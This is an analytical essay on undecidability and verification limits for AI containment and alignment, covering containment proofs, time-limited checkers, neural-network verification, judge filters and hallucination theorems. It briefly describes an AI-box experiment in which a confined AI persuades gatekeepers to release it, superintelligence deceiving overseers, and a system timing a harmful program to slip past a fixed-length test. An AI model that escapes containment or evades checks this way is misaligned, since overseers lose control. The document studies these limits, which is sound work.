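Whether containment is semantic depends on the definition. Fox accepts that it is semantic, and therefore undecidable, if only a machine's outputs count, which is how he reads the definition used by Alfonseca and colleagues. But he thinks a contained machine should also not leak dangerous information while it works. Take a contained machine M, and let N be a machine that writes a dangerous secret on its tape, erases it, and then does exactly what M does. N computes the same function as M, but anyone who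 watches its tape can read the secret. So M is contained and N is not, which makes containment syntactic under Fox's definition. Rice's theorem then does not apply, and Fox concludes that the decidability of containment remains an open question. Gumbau Mezquita takes the opposite view, that safety is about what a system does and not about its source code.

Fox is right about Rice's theorem, but his objection does not affect Theorem 1, which Alfonseca and colleagues prove by a direct reduction. The same reduction works for Fox's own definition of containment. If merely running T counts as safe, a machine that runs T on I and reveals a secret if T halts is contained if and only if T runs for ever. No algorithm can therefore decide containment in general, even though his definition is syntactic. To avoid this, Fox would need a stricter definition under which a machine counts as uncontained just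 because it runs unknown programs. A checker could enforce such a rule by reading the code, and the rule might be a good one, but it would exclude many harmless machines.

Fox also conjectures that a machine counts as intelligent or moral only if it works within some time limit. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would have been less impressed. A self-driving bus carrying twenty schoolchildren may have less than a second to choose between a cliff, a cyclist and an oncoming car, and a machine that deliberates too long in almost every such case is not moral. Any machine has slower equivalents that compute the same function, so a trait with a time limit can't be semantic, and Rice's theorem again does not apply.

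But whether a machine keeps to a time limit is itself undecidable. We can build a machine that, given an input of n symbols, runs T on I for n steps, then stops if T is still running and loops for ever if T has halted. This machine keeps to a generous time limit on every input if and only if T never halts on I, so a checker for the time limit would solve the halting problem. Fox shows that one short proof of undecidability fails for the traits we care about, but this gives little reason to hope that the traits are decidable.

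His objection is stronger against another claim by Alfonseca and colleagues, that we may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived. Their argument for this relies only on Rice's theorem, so it fails if intelligence requires speed. Even if the argument succeeded, people trying to find out would have a particular machine to examine, and could start by testing it on hard problems.

Fox expects containment to be undecidable, partly because of an experiment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a box and tried, over a chat window, to persuade a human gatekeeper to let him out. He succeeded in three of five games. This is a good reason to worry about human gatekeepers, but it is not evidence about undecidability, because a gatekeeper can be fooled whether or not the question is decidable.

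### The authors' concessions and the headlines

The journal version adds a paragraph to the preprint in which Alfonseca and colleagues note that people deal with other incomputable problems, such as checking source code, by accepting approximate solutions. In practice, they write, we face at best "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful.

A low error rate offers little protection if a superintelligence can search for the controller's mistakes. But those mistakes don't have to be dangerous, because a controller that blocks every doubtful run can stop every harmful one and err only by blocking harmless ones.

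Alfonseca and colleagues concede that nobody can prove that opening an app on a smartphone will not set off a chain of events that ends in a nuclear war. People use their phones anyway, because they are confident that they are not in "one of the troublesome cases". Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, but they admit that computability theory cannot settle this. HaltHarm would also run on a phone, so if Theorem 1 showed that nobody can contain a superintelligence, it would also show that nobody can contain a phone. The reasons to fear a superintelligence more than a phone must therefore come from other considerations, such as what it could do and how well it could deceive the people in charge of it.

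In 2016 the technology news site Motherboard reported on the preprint, and IMDEA Networks (2016), the institute of one of the co-authors, reposted the article in August. The article described a superintelligence whose program contains every other program in existence. It said that containing the AI would first require simulating it, "but it already simulates everything else, and so we arrive at a paradox". There is no such paradox, because one universal machine can simulate another. The contradiction in the proof comes from supposing that a checker exists. The article added that the result was only theory, and that people might be able to make an algorithm behave properly even if no other algorithm could predict it. But Manuel Alfonseca told Motherboard that he did not believe it would be feasible to make sure that a superintelligent AI never harms people.

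The Max Planck Society's press release for the journal version, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, went further than the paper. It announced that the team had shown it would be "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI", leaving out the word "total", which the team had added to their abstract, and not mentioning approximate solutions. It also quoted co-author Iyad Rahwan, who said that a containment algorithm might inadvertently halt its own operations. Observers would then not know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI, which would make the algorithm "unusable". This is a fair complaint about a controller that simulates the AI for as long as necessary. If the controller instead blocks the AI when a time limit runs out, observers will know which has happened, although it will sometimes block a harmless run.

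CSER wrote its reply partly because many popular summaries presented the paper as proof that nobody can design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. Similar claims appear in academic work, such as Haider's paper on AI containment, which includes the halting problem among the results that "collectively prove the impossibility of AI containment". Haider defines complete control as full predictability of the system's actions and total adherence to safety requirements. Full predictability is impossible for any system that can run arbitrary programs, including the system with the green light, even though that system is safe.

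## What can be verified when programs, inputs or time are restricted

Halting is decidable for machines with a fixed amount of memory, which include every real computer. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so running it for 2^m steps without new input shows whether it ever halts or does something forbidden.

Strictly speaking, then, undecidability disappears for any particular real computer. But even 300 bits of memory, enough to store about 37 letters, have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the problem for real machines is how much computation an answer takes.

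### Time limits

A time limit has the same effect as a memory limit. If a program may run for only T steps, we can run it in isolation for T steps and see whether it does anything forbidden. This works even for HaltHarm, the containment proof's example of a program that harms people once another program halts. No checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program.

Complexity theorists know the underlying result as the time-hierarchy theorem. The preprint *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* adapts its proof, which is a version of Turing's diagonal argument, to programs that an AI system submits for approval:

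1. Assume that a checker C always predicts correctly whether a program will perform a forbidden act within T steps.
2. Write a program D that runs C on D's own text. If C answers "safe", D performs the act. If C answers "unsafe", D does nothing.
3. If C answers with time to spare, D does the opposite of what C predicted within the T steps, and C is wrong.
4. Since C is never wrong, its answer must come too late for D to use. C therefore needs about T steps to judge D, apart from the overhead of running one program inside another.

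The program D can be very short even if the time limit T is enormous, because D only has to contain the number T. A trillion, for example, takes 40 binary digits. The time needed for checking can therefore grow exponentially with the length of the program. A checker that is always right about machines with m bits of memory also needs roughly m bits or more itself.

Checking a program perfectly in advance therefore takes about as long, in the worst case, as running it in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden act. Any checker that is faster on every program must sometimes make a mistake or answer "unknown". The sandbox also handles only the input that arrives, whereas a guarantee in advance must cover every possible input. A system that accepts 1,000 characters of eight bits each has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸.

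### Neural networks

A neural network always finishes running, but checking it is hard because it has so many possible inputs. In a ReLU network, the simplest common type, each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. One might want to know whether any input within a given range can push the network's output above some limit. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, cites a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that problems of this kind are NP-complete. This means a proposed answer is easy to check, but a fast method for always finding one would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

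A short reduction shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a logic puzzle with yes-or-no variables and rules such as "x or y or not z". Build a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, and for this rule let it compute

1 − max(0, 1 − x − y − (1 − z)).

If every input is 0 or 1, the result is 1 when the inputs satisfy the rule and 0 when they violate it. To favor 0 and 1 over values in between, the network also computes |x − ½| for each input, which reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and 1. The network then adds these values to the results for all the rules. With m rules and n variables, the total can reach m + n/2 only if some set of yes-or-no answers satisfies every rule. A checker that could always determine whether the output reaches this limit could therefore determine whether any such puzzle has a solution.

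Agarwal names two tools for verifying neural networks, Reluplex and Marabou, and considers them practical for moderate-sized components such as embedded controllers. Once we know which units output zero, the rest of the network is a linear formula and easy to check. The number of combinations of zero and nonzero units can double with each added unit, but a good tool rules out many at once. Both tools check linear requirements, such as that an output stays below a limit. Nobody has written "do not deceive the user" as a linear requirement, so for a large language model the missing specification is at least as serious an obstacle as the computing time.

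### Language models and agents

A single pass through a language model is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, so it always ends. To write a reply, the model makes one pass for each new piece of text until it produces a marker that ends the reply. It might never produce the marker, so developers set a maximum length.

An agent adds another loop, in which software around the model carries out the model's instructions, such as searching the web or running code, and feeds the results back for another round. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that this outer loop has no built-in end, though each pass through the model does.

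Agarwal notes that today's language models are not strictly universal machines, because they have a fixed maximum text length and limited numerical precision. Rice's theorem therefore does not apply to the model alone, although other researchers have shown that some idealised versions are universal. An agent that keeps notes in files and runs its own code comes much closer to being universal, because its operator can always add more storage, though the operator can also limit the number of steps it takes.

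### AI systems that always halt

Melo and colleagues argue that developers should build such limits into AI systems. They accept that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, so they propose building systems from parts with proven properties and ensuring that the whole always halts, a requirement they compare to mortality in living things. They first made this argument in a 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, and *Scientific Reports* published a longer version in May 2025.

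Their main claim is that if we can be sure a system halts, its alignment becomes decidable. A small change to a construction in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* shows that this is false in general. For any program M, we can write a program A that receives a number n and runs M in isolation for up to n steps. If M has halted by then, A gives a harmful answer. Otherwise it gives a harmless one. A halts on every input, because it never runs M for more than n steps. But A is safe on every input if and only if M never halts, and no algorithm can decide for every M whether it halts.

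A single time limit that applies to all inputs makes alignment decidable. If a system always stops within a million steps, it can read at most a million symbols of its input, so there are only finitely many cases to check. A has no such limit, because it takes longer for larger values of n. Melo and colleagues work through the example of a neural network whose inputs are all L bits long, which leaves 2^L cases. One of their proposals, a counter that stops the whole system after a fixed number of steps, also meets the requirement.

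They concede that a decidable problem may still take too many steps to solve in practice, and suggest a limit of around 2⁸⁰ steps. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need two weeks to run that many for one input.

Melo and colleagues also propose a utility function that subtracts a growing penalty for time, so that continuing eventually becomes worse than stopping. They say this guarantees halting, but it does so only if the system actually maximises that function. The guarantee therefore assumes a solution to what they call "inner alignment", the problem of whether a system pursues the objective its developers specified. A counter outside the system's control does not need this assumption.

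The most useful part of the paper is probably a filter that doesn't require checking all the inputs. A "judge" program examines each output from the model, and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless default. As long as the model and the judge always halt, every output that leaves the system has the judge's approval. The paper acknowledges that writing the judge is difficult. An agent also needs a judge that checks sequences of actions, since a hundred small bank transfers may each look fine but together empty an account.

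Programmers already use languages that accept only programs certain to halt. A reply to the forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* gives the example of Coq, which is also a tool for checking proofs. Coq users still have to prove what their programs compute, as one would expect, because the program A above can be written in Coq.

### Finite computers of every size

Gumbau Mezquita replies in his 2026 preprint that restricting AI to finite, halting machines only moves the difficulty elsewhere. He relies on a result about first-order logic, the standard logic for describing objects and the relations between them. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the sentences of this logic that are true in every finite structure.

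The proof is another reduction from the halting problem. For any Turing machine M, a sentence can describe a complete run of M on a grid, with time along one side and the squares of the tape along the other. Some finite grid fits this description exactly when M halts, because a halting run uses only finitely many steps and squares. The negation of the sentence is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when M runs forever, and no method can confirm all such cases.

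Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that nobody can certify a safety property "across all possible finite hardware configurations". That is correct, but these configurations have no upper limit on size. Exhaustive search can check all structures up to a given size, because there are only finitely many of them. The theorem therefore rules out a general method for guaranteeing that such a property holds however much memory a system later acquires. He thinks a self-modifying system needs this guarantee, since it may end up in any of these configurations. But an operator could limit the system's memory and require a new check before each expansion.

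Even within one finite environment, he argues, checking takes too much computation in the worst case. He assumes that describing a self-modifying AI system takes a logic so expressive that checking becomes PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly a vast amount of time. He then claims that every method must take at least exponential time unless P = PSPACE, that is, unless all those problems have fast solutions. This claim is too strong. If P and PSPACE differ, no method for a PSPACE-hard problem runs in polynomial time, but that does not rule out running times between polynomial and exponential, such as n^(log n).

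He also concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a system certified as safe today will still be safe after it next modifies itself, but he proves only that, for a broad class of self-modification rules, no algorithm can determine whether a system's safety status will stay the same. In his example, a program counts as safe if it halts on every input, and the modification makes it run for ever on every input except 0. No program is safe after that, so an algorithm that always answers "no" correctly predicts whether a certified program will still be safe. Whether a program's status will stay the same is undecidable in this example only because the question also covers programs whose present safety is unknown.

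His conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose a program counts as safe if it outputs 0 when given 0. Suppose also that the modified program, when given 0, first runs the old program on 1 and outputs 0 only once that run finishes. The modified program is then safe if and only if the old program halts on 1, which no algorithm can determine in general, even when the old program is safe.

### Testing a system and reading its weights

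Agarwal's preprint, in a version from May 2026, argues that three requirements on a verifier conflict:

- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it never rejects an aligned one, and its certificates cover every possible input.
- Tractability: it finishes in polynomial time.

The argument rests on two theorems, which Agarwal presents as independent barriers. One is that neural networks are computationally hard to verify. Agarwal states this for "any non-trivial alignment property", which is too broad. For example, we can check whether a network's output on the input 0 is at least 0, a non-trivial property, by running the network once. But the theorem does hold for linear requirements over a whole range of inputs if P and NP differ, and that alone is enough to establish the conflict.

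The other theorem concerns testing. Agarwal's example is a system with a single internal number θ, which outputs 1 if its input is above θ and 0 otherwise. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only for inputs between those two numbers. However many tests a verifier runs, the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems may lie in a gap between the tested inputs.

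This argument is sound for a verifier that can only submit inputs and observe outputs. But Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, so here the verifier could read θ and compare it with 0.05. The claim that this barrier would remain even if P = NP therefore fails for verifiers that can read a system's weights.

Agarwal's own experiment uses a verifier of that kind. Interval bound propagation takes a range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain all the outputs, so one calculation covers infinitely many inputs. Agarwal trained a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 for every input in a square. The method certified a box covering 49 per cent of the square, but was inconclusive for one covering 64 per cent.

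The result shows only a weakness of this method, although Agarwal presents it as confirmation of the conflict. Each hidden unit switches between zero and non-zero output along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 regions. The network is linear within each region, so a computer could check all of them exactly in well under a second.

The testing theorem still matters in practice because people usually evaluate language models by prompting them and reading the answers. Agarwal recommends that anyone making a safety claim should state which of the three requirements it gives up and which inputs it covers. This is good advice whether or not both theorems hold as stated.

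### Small machines and random programs

All of these results concern worst cases. Examining the smallest Turing machines is one way to see how soon hard cases appear. In 1962 Tibor Radó defined S(n) as the largest number of steps that any machine with n states and two symbols can make, starting from a blank tape, before it halts. Finding these record-holding machines is called the busy beaver game. An n-state machine still running after S(n) steps will never halt, so no algorithm can compute S(n) for every n, but people can still try to work out individual values.

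By 1983 researchers had proved that S(4) = 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. A year later Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted that nobody would ever prove that no halting five-state machine runs longer. The problem was still open in January 2021, when Alfonseca and colleagues published the journal version of their containment paper. An online collaboration, most of whose members had no academic post, completed the proof in 2024.

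*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how collaborators determined which five-state, two-symbol Turing machines halt when started on a blank tape. There are almost 17 trillion possible tables of instructions, but leaving out duplicates and instructions that a machine never reaches cuts the number to 181,385,789 machines. The collaborators wrote programs that can each settle a large family of them. To show that a machine never halts, most of these programs look for a set of configurations that includes the starting one, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never halts. The programs could not settle thirteen machines, so the collaborators proved those cases individually. One of the thirteen falls into a loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps.

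Coq checked the entire argument, including the correctness of the programs and the results of running them. Anyone who trusts Coq needs to read only a 121-line file of definitions and main statements. Halting from a blank tape is now a solved problem for five-state machines, because any such machine that has not halted after 47,176,870 steps never will.

Determining whether every six-state Turing machine halts may be too difficult. Of about 33 billion such machines, some 1,214 remained undecided when Blanchard and colleagues wrote. One of these, Antihydra, is equivalent to a process that starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down. The machine halts if, at any point, the sequence has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. A rough calculation puts the chance of this below 1 in 10^224,000,000, but nobody knows how to prove that it never happens.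 Nobody designed Antihydra to be difficult, which counts against CSER's view that unpredictable programs take deliberate effort to write.

Such machines seem to be rare, though. In 2006 Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved that a simple algorithm settles the halting problem for almost all Turing machines whose tape has a left end and which stop if they run off it. The proportion it settles approaches 100 per cent as the number of states grows. As long as a randomly chosen machine keeps entering new states, it is equally likely to move left or right at each step. A large machine has so many states that it will almost certainly run off the end before it repeats one. The theorem is not very reassuring, since it relies on most random machines running off the tape before they do anything interesting. The proof also fails if the tape is endless in both directions.

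An experiment in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* used 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6 per cent performed a forbidden operation. An eight-step test missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions. A 64-step test missed two programs in the entire sample, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. These figures exclude programs that the experimenter could not classify, which are the ones most likely to perform a forbidden operation late.

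Random programs are also a poor model of the programs that matter for AI safety. A capable system could get a harmful program past a 128-step test just by making the program wait for 129 steps. The experiment is better evidence about accidents, but still limited, because people and AI systems write programs for a purpose, with long loops that random programs seldom contain.

### Verified software

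Engineers who want a guarantee can write a program and its proof together, changing the code wherever the proof is too difficult, instead of starting from an arbitrary program. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof of this kind for seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the core program that controls what other programs may do. A proof checker confirmed that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code always behave as a precise specification requires. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of low-level code were correct.

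The seL4 kernel runs whatever programs its users install, so nobody can predict in general whether the software on a computer that uses it will halt. But later proofs showed that, if the system is set up correctly, a program cannot change data it has no permission to change. This guarantee depends on the kernel rather than the program, so it covers every program anyone might run, including ones that no checker could analyse.

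An AI agent could run on such a kernel, and the proof would guarantee limits on which files and devices it could use, even if nobody understood how its neural network worked. But the proof would not cover what the agent does with its permissions. If the agent is allowed to send email, for example, the kernel would not stop it from sending a fraudulent message.

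## Undecidability as a limit on what AI can answer

Turing's result limits which questions AI systems can answer and what people can verify about those systems. Some people conclude from this that machines will never match human mathematicians, and others have more recently concluded that language models will never stop making things up.

### The mathematical objection

Turing (1950) discussed the comparison with people in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper in which he proposed the imitation game. In this game, an interrogator puts written questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Any machine that plays it will get some yes-or-no questions wrong or never answer them, however long it has. Turing used the name "mathematical objection" for the argument that this limit applies to machines but not to the human intellect.

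Turing's example is to describe a machine and ask whether it will ever answer "yes" to any question. He noted that the machine under test must fail if the described machine has a certain simple relation to it, but he did not explain the relation. The diagonal method supplies one. Let M be the machine under test, and let N be a machine that ignores the question it is given, runs M on the question of whether N will ever answer "yes", and gives the opposite of M's answer. If M answers "no", N answers "yes", so M is wrong. If M answers "yes", N only ever answers "no", so M is wrong. If M never answers, neither does N, so M has failed to give the correct answer, which is "no".

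Turing replied that nobody had shown that the human intellect is free of such limits. He admitted that M's failure gives us "a certain feeling of superiority", but thought that we give too many wrong answers ourselves to be very pleased about it. We also outdo only M, since another machine may answer the question about N correctly.

In his *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine* (1947), Turing asked for "fair play" for machines. He argued that a machine that has to sort provable formulas from unprovable ones without error must sometimes fail to answer, whereas a mathematician would look for new methods. But mathematicians make mistakes when they try new methods, and we forgive them. If we allowed the machine occasional mistakes too, it could answer in those cases. Turing concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

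A halting checker can eventually settle on the right answer for every program if it is allowed to make mistakes first. It answers "runs for ever" at once, then runs the program and changes its answer to "halts" if the program halts. A checker that cannot change its answer cannot be right for every program. But nobody can tell in general whether the current answer is the final one.

Turing's slogan that an infallible machine cannot be intelligent goes too far. A checker that sometimes answers "unknown" but never gives a wrong answer is infallible, and it may still be very clever about the programs it does settle. Mathematicians also leave questions open, and nobody considers them unintelligent for doing so.

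### Lucas and Penrose

The philosopher John Lucas (not the Lucas who traced the origins of the halting problem) defended a version of the objection in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose did so in a book in 1989. They relied on Gödel's theorem. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that some machine F can prove exactly the statements that a certain mathematician can prove.
2. By Gödel's theorem, if F is consistent, there is a true statement G that F cannot prove. G amounts to the claim that F will never prove G.
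3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can prove something that F cannot, which contradicts the supposition. Since F could be any machine, no machine is equivalent to the mathematician.

The standard reply is that the mathematician may not be able to see that G is true. Gödel's proof shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove this conditional statement itself if it contains enough arithmetic. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to match the mathematician's own reasoning, and a core objection in Panigrahy and Sharan's *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) is that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. Gottlob Frege, for example, trusted the axioms on which he had built arithmetic until Bertrand Russell showed him in 1902 that they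 led to a contradiction.

Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If the mathematician is equivalent to a consistent F, then the mathematician cannot prove that F is consistent either. The third step therefore assumes that the mathematician can do something F cannot, which is what Lucas and Penrose set out to prove. Someone who is equivalent to a machine may also not know which machine it is, and so could not write down the right G.

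### Systems that people trust

Panigrahy and Sharan make the assumption of consistency explicit. They do not claim that people can outdo every machine, only that people can outdo a machine that never errs if they already assume that it never errs. Their paper appeared at a computer science conference, FORC, as Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*. It defines three properties:

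- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. On every problem it either answers correctly or abstains, for instance by answering "don't know".
- A group of people trusts a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

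The theorem is that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. The main example is judging whether a program is "well-behaved", meaning that it halts on every input.

In the simplest case, the system A always halts and does not use chance. Suppose a program K runs A to check whether K itself is well-behaved. If A outputs "well-behaved", K loops for ever; otherwise, K halts. An accurate A cannot output "well-behaved", because K would then loop for ever, so K halts. The same argument applies to a halting checker that never errs but may output "unknown". Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can prove in a few lines that K halts, but A can never output that K is well-behaved.

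The full proof also covers systems that use chance or may never stop. A program cannot simply run such a system and wait for an answer, so Panigrahy and Sharan use traces. A trace is a complete record of one run of A, and a program can always check in finite time whether a proposed trace is genuine. Their new program, L, receives a program P and a proposed trace T of A's examination of P, and does the following:

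1. If T is not genuine, or does not end with the verdict "well-behaved", L returns 0.
2. If T is genuine and ends with "well-behaved", L runs P on the pair (P, T) and outputs the word "Not" followed by P's output.

If A is accurate, L always halts, because it runs P only when A has correctly judged P to be well-behaved. Suppose that some run of A judges L itself to be well-behaved, and let T be the trace of that run. Given L and T, L runs itself on the same pair and has to output "Not" followed by its own output. No finite text equals itself with an extra word in front, so L cannot halt on this input. This contradicts the fact that L always halts if A is accurate, so no run of an accurate A can judge L to be well-behaved, even by guessing.

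(Panigrahy and Sharan state this last step for any system, but it requires accuracy. A careless system that calls every program well-behaved would say so about L too, and L would then run for ever on that trace. The theorem survives because it assumes accuracy anyway.)

Panigrahy and Sharan point out that training a better system to recognise L only leads to a new version of L built around that system. They also prove a version of the result with a time limit of T steps, in which an accurate A must answer "don't know" about a certain program unless A runs for almost T steps. A person who trusts A can prove that the program does not halt within the limit, and the proof is equally short however large T is. They extend these results to planning and to finding routes through a network by treating the stages of a program's run as positions on a map.

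### How much depends on trust

Tom can prove that K halts because K consults A, not Tom. The same construction works on people. Suppose a program sends Ruth a message asking whether the program will halt. If she says yes, it runs forever. If she says anything else, or doesn't reply within a day, it halts. If Ruth never makes a false claim, she cannot say yes, so the program halts. Tom can prove this if he trusts her, and so could an AI system that trusted her. Ruth may also know that the program will halt, but telling it so would make it run forever.

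By Panigrahy and Sharan's definition, Ruth would lack human-level reasoning. They say they are not arguing that human reasoning is generally superior, and their theorem gives no reason to believe that it is. The theorem shows that nobody can truthfully answer a question if giving the answer makes it false. Turing made much the same point about petty triumphs over a particular machine.

The definition of trust also has odd consequences. If nobody trusts an accurate system, the theorem does not apply to it, because nobody can complete the proof that K halts. As soon as one person trusts the system, even without good reason, it no longer counts as human-level, although nothing about it has changed. In the 2025 version, a system was trusted if it was "scientifically accepted (or assumed)" that it never errs, and the human solution needed a "scientifically acceptable" proof. The 2026 version requires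 only that some group of people assume the system never errs, which is clearer but easier to satisfy.

Mathematicians normally call a proof conditional if it depends on an unproved assumption. The result would be more impressive for a system that people could prove to be accurate. People can prove the accuracy of very simple checkers, such as one that runs a program for a million steps and then gives up, but no one considers those human-level. Today's language models make false claims, so they are not accurate in this sense, and the theorem does not limit them.

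Panigrahy and Sharan relax the accuracy requirement in one way. Suppose that A always stops and makes random choices, so that it says "halts" about a program with some probability p. They require the program's true probability of halting to be within 0.25 of p, and likewise for "does not halt". Even then, A always abstains on some program that halts with a probability of at least 0.99. They call this requirement calibration, but it is stricter than the usual kind because it has to hold for each program separately. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 70 per cent chance, even if some of those forecasts were poor.

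The first version of the paper used more dramatic and much less accurate terms for the same properties. It called a system "safe" if the system never makes a false claim, and used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for what the published version calls human-level reasoning. Its main result was therefore that a safe and trusted system cannot be an AGI. That sentence alone could mislead a reader into thinking that Panigrahy and Sharan had proved powerful AI to be dangerous. By their definition, a system that gets one birthday wrong is unsafe, and a system can design weapons and still be safe if it never makes a false claim.

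The published version also proves more in one respect. In 2025 Panigrahy and Sharan wrote that they believed the result would extend from halting to other properties of programs, as Rice's theorem does. The 2026 paper contains such an extension, which they say includes properties relevant to safety. They also note that programs that consult an AI system may not be far-fetched once such systems are good at many things. That seems right, since developers already write software that calls language models, though few write it to do the opposite of what the model predicts.

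### The proof that every language model hallucinates

Turing's 1950 paper also distinguished two kinds of machine error. In an "error of functioning", the machine does not work as its designers intended. In an "error of conclusion", it works as intended, but its output is false. When a language model makes up a court case, its calculations have usually run correctly, so this is an error of conclusion. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

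Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) claim to have proved, in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, that nobody can eliminate hallucinations from language models. They treat a language model as a computable function that gives an answer to every string of text. They represent the truth as another function, f, which gives the one correct answer to each string. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, its answer to at least one string differs from f's.

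The proof begins with any collection of models that an algorithm can list. One such collection is the models whose running time is bounded by a polynomial in the length of the input, which Xu and colleagues say includes all existing language models. Because a model changes as it trains, they list every stage of every model as h₀, h₁, h₂, …, and they list all strings as s₀, s₁, s₂, …. Then they define f so that its answer to s₀ differs from h₀'s, its answer to s₁ differs from h₁'s, and so on down the diagonal. Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one string, and f is computable because an algorithm can produce the list and run the models.

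A small change to f makes every model wrong about all but finitely many strings. If f's answer to each string sᵢ differs from the answers of all the models from h₀ to hᵢ, then each model hⱼ is wrong about sⱼ and every string after it.

No algorithm can list all the computable functions that always give an answer. If one could, the function f, which is built to differ from every function on the list, would itself be computable and always give an answer. It would then have to be on the list, which is a contradiction. Xu and colleagues therefore cover the general case by taking one model at a time, so that each model has its own f. A later paper, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), argues that all computable models can be put in a computable list because there are only countably many of them, which does not follow. Its proof works only for smaller collections, such as its example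 of the polynomial-time models.

### What the diagonal proof shows about real answers

The function f need not match the truth. Xu and colleagues use the example of whether a shark is a fish or a mammal, to which f should answer "Fish". But if the model at the relevant place in the list answers "Fish", the f in the proof gives some other answer. The theorem therefore shows that for every model there is some possible set of right answers that the model does not match. It does not show that the model is wrong about anything in the actual world.

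Xu and colleagues argue that hallucination is also inevitable in the real world because their formal world is part of it. This is the weakest step in the paper. A program that adds any two whole numbers correctly and answers "I don't know" to everything else never says anything false. Yet Xu and colleagues remark that any model that answers some questions it has not seen in training "will hallucinate in some formal world", and this includes the adding program, because 2 + 2 is 5 in some formal world.

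A better argument starts from the fact that any given program either halts or does not. A model that must answer yes or no to every halting question will get infinitely many of them wrong. If it got only finitely many wrong, a programmer could add a list of corrections and obtain a perfect halting checker, which Turing proved impossible. This argument is sound, but it applies only if the model is not allowed to answer "I don't know".

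*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) extends the diagonal proof to models with randomized outputs and to questions with several correct answers. It illustrates the limit with a request for a grammatical sentence that the model is incapable of generating. People can't speak a sentence that they are incapable of speaking, either. A sensible response is to point out that the request is impossible to fulfill, which a language model can do.

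Xu and colleagues also discuss more natural tasks that existing models are too slow to complete. One is to list every n-character string that can be made from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 100 the list has about 10³⁰ entries, so any model with a realistic time limit must fail. People and ordinary software would fail for the same reason.

They concede that their theorem does not cover models that can draw on external knowledge, because such models learn about f from something other than training examples. That is correct if the external source contains the answers. But a calculator or a code interpreter is also a program, so the proof also applies to the model and the tool together. They also conclude that language models cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids or human control. There may be good reasons for such a rule, but the theorem is not one of them,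 because it does not establish how often a model will be wrong.

### Infinitely many errors with a small probability

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the diagonal result and strengthen it. They show that a single set of right answers exists on which every computable model errs infinitely often. No algorithm can produce these answers, because that algorithm would itself be a model that makes no errors. They then prove that the probability of an error can still be made arbitrarily small.

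The two results are compatible because an infinite set can have a tiny probability. If you toss a coin until it lands heads, the chance that you need more than 20 tosses is less than one in a million, even though there are infinitely many numbers above 20. Similarly, a model may be wrong about infinitely many questions that hardly anyone will ever ask.

Suzuki and colleagues prove their result with a method they call the Rote Memorizer. It stores every question in its training data with the answer given there, repeats that answer if someone asks the question again, and otherwise returns an empty text. Very long questions are rare and there are only finitely many short ones, so with enough training data the method will have stored almost every question anyone is likely to ask. The method works whatever the right answers are.

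The method needs an impractical amount of data. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, and the required data grows exponentially with the length of the questions. Suzuki and colleagues prove that no other method can do much better unless it makes assumptions about language. They do not recommend the method and present it only to show that the diagonal argument cannot explain the errors people see in practice. If those errors are a problem, they conclude, the cause is the data or the algorithm.

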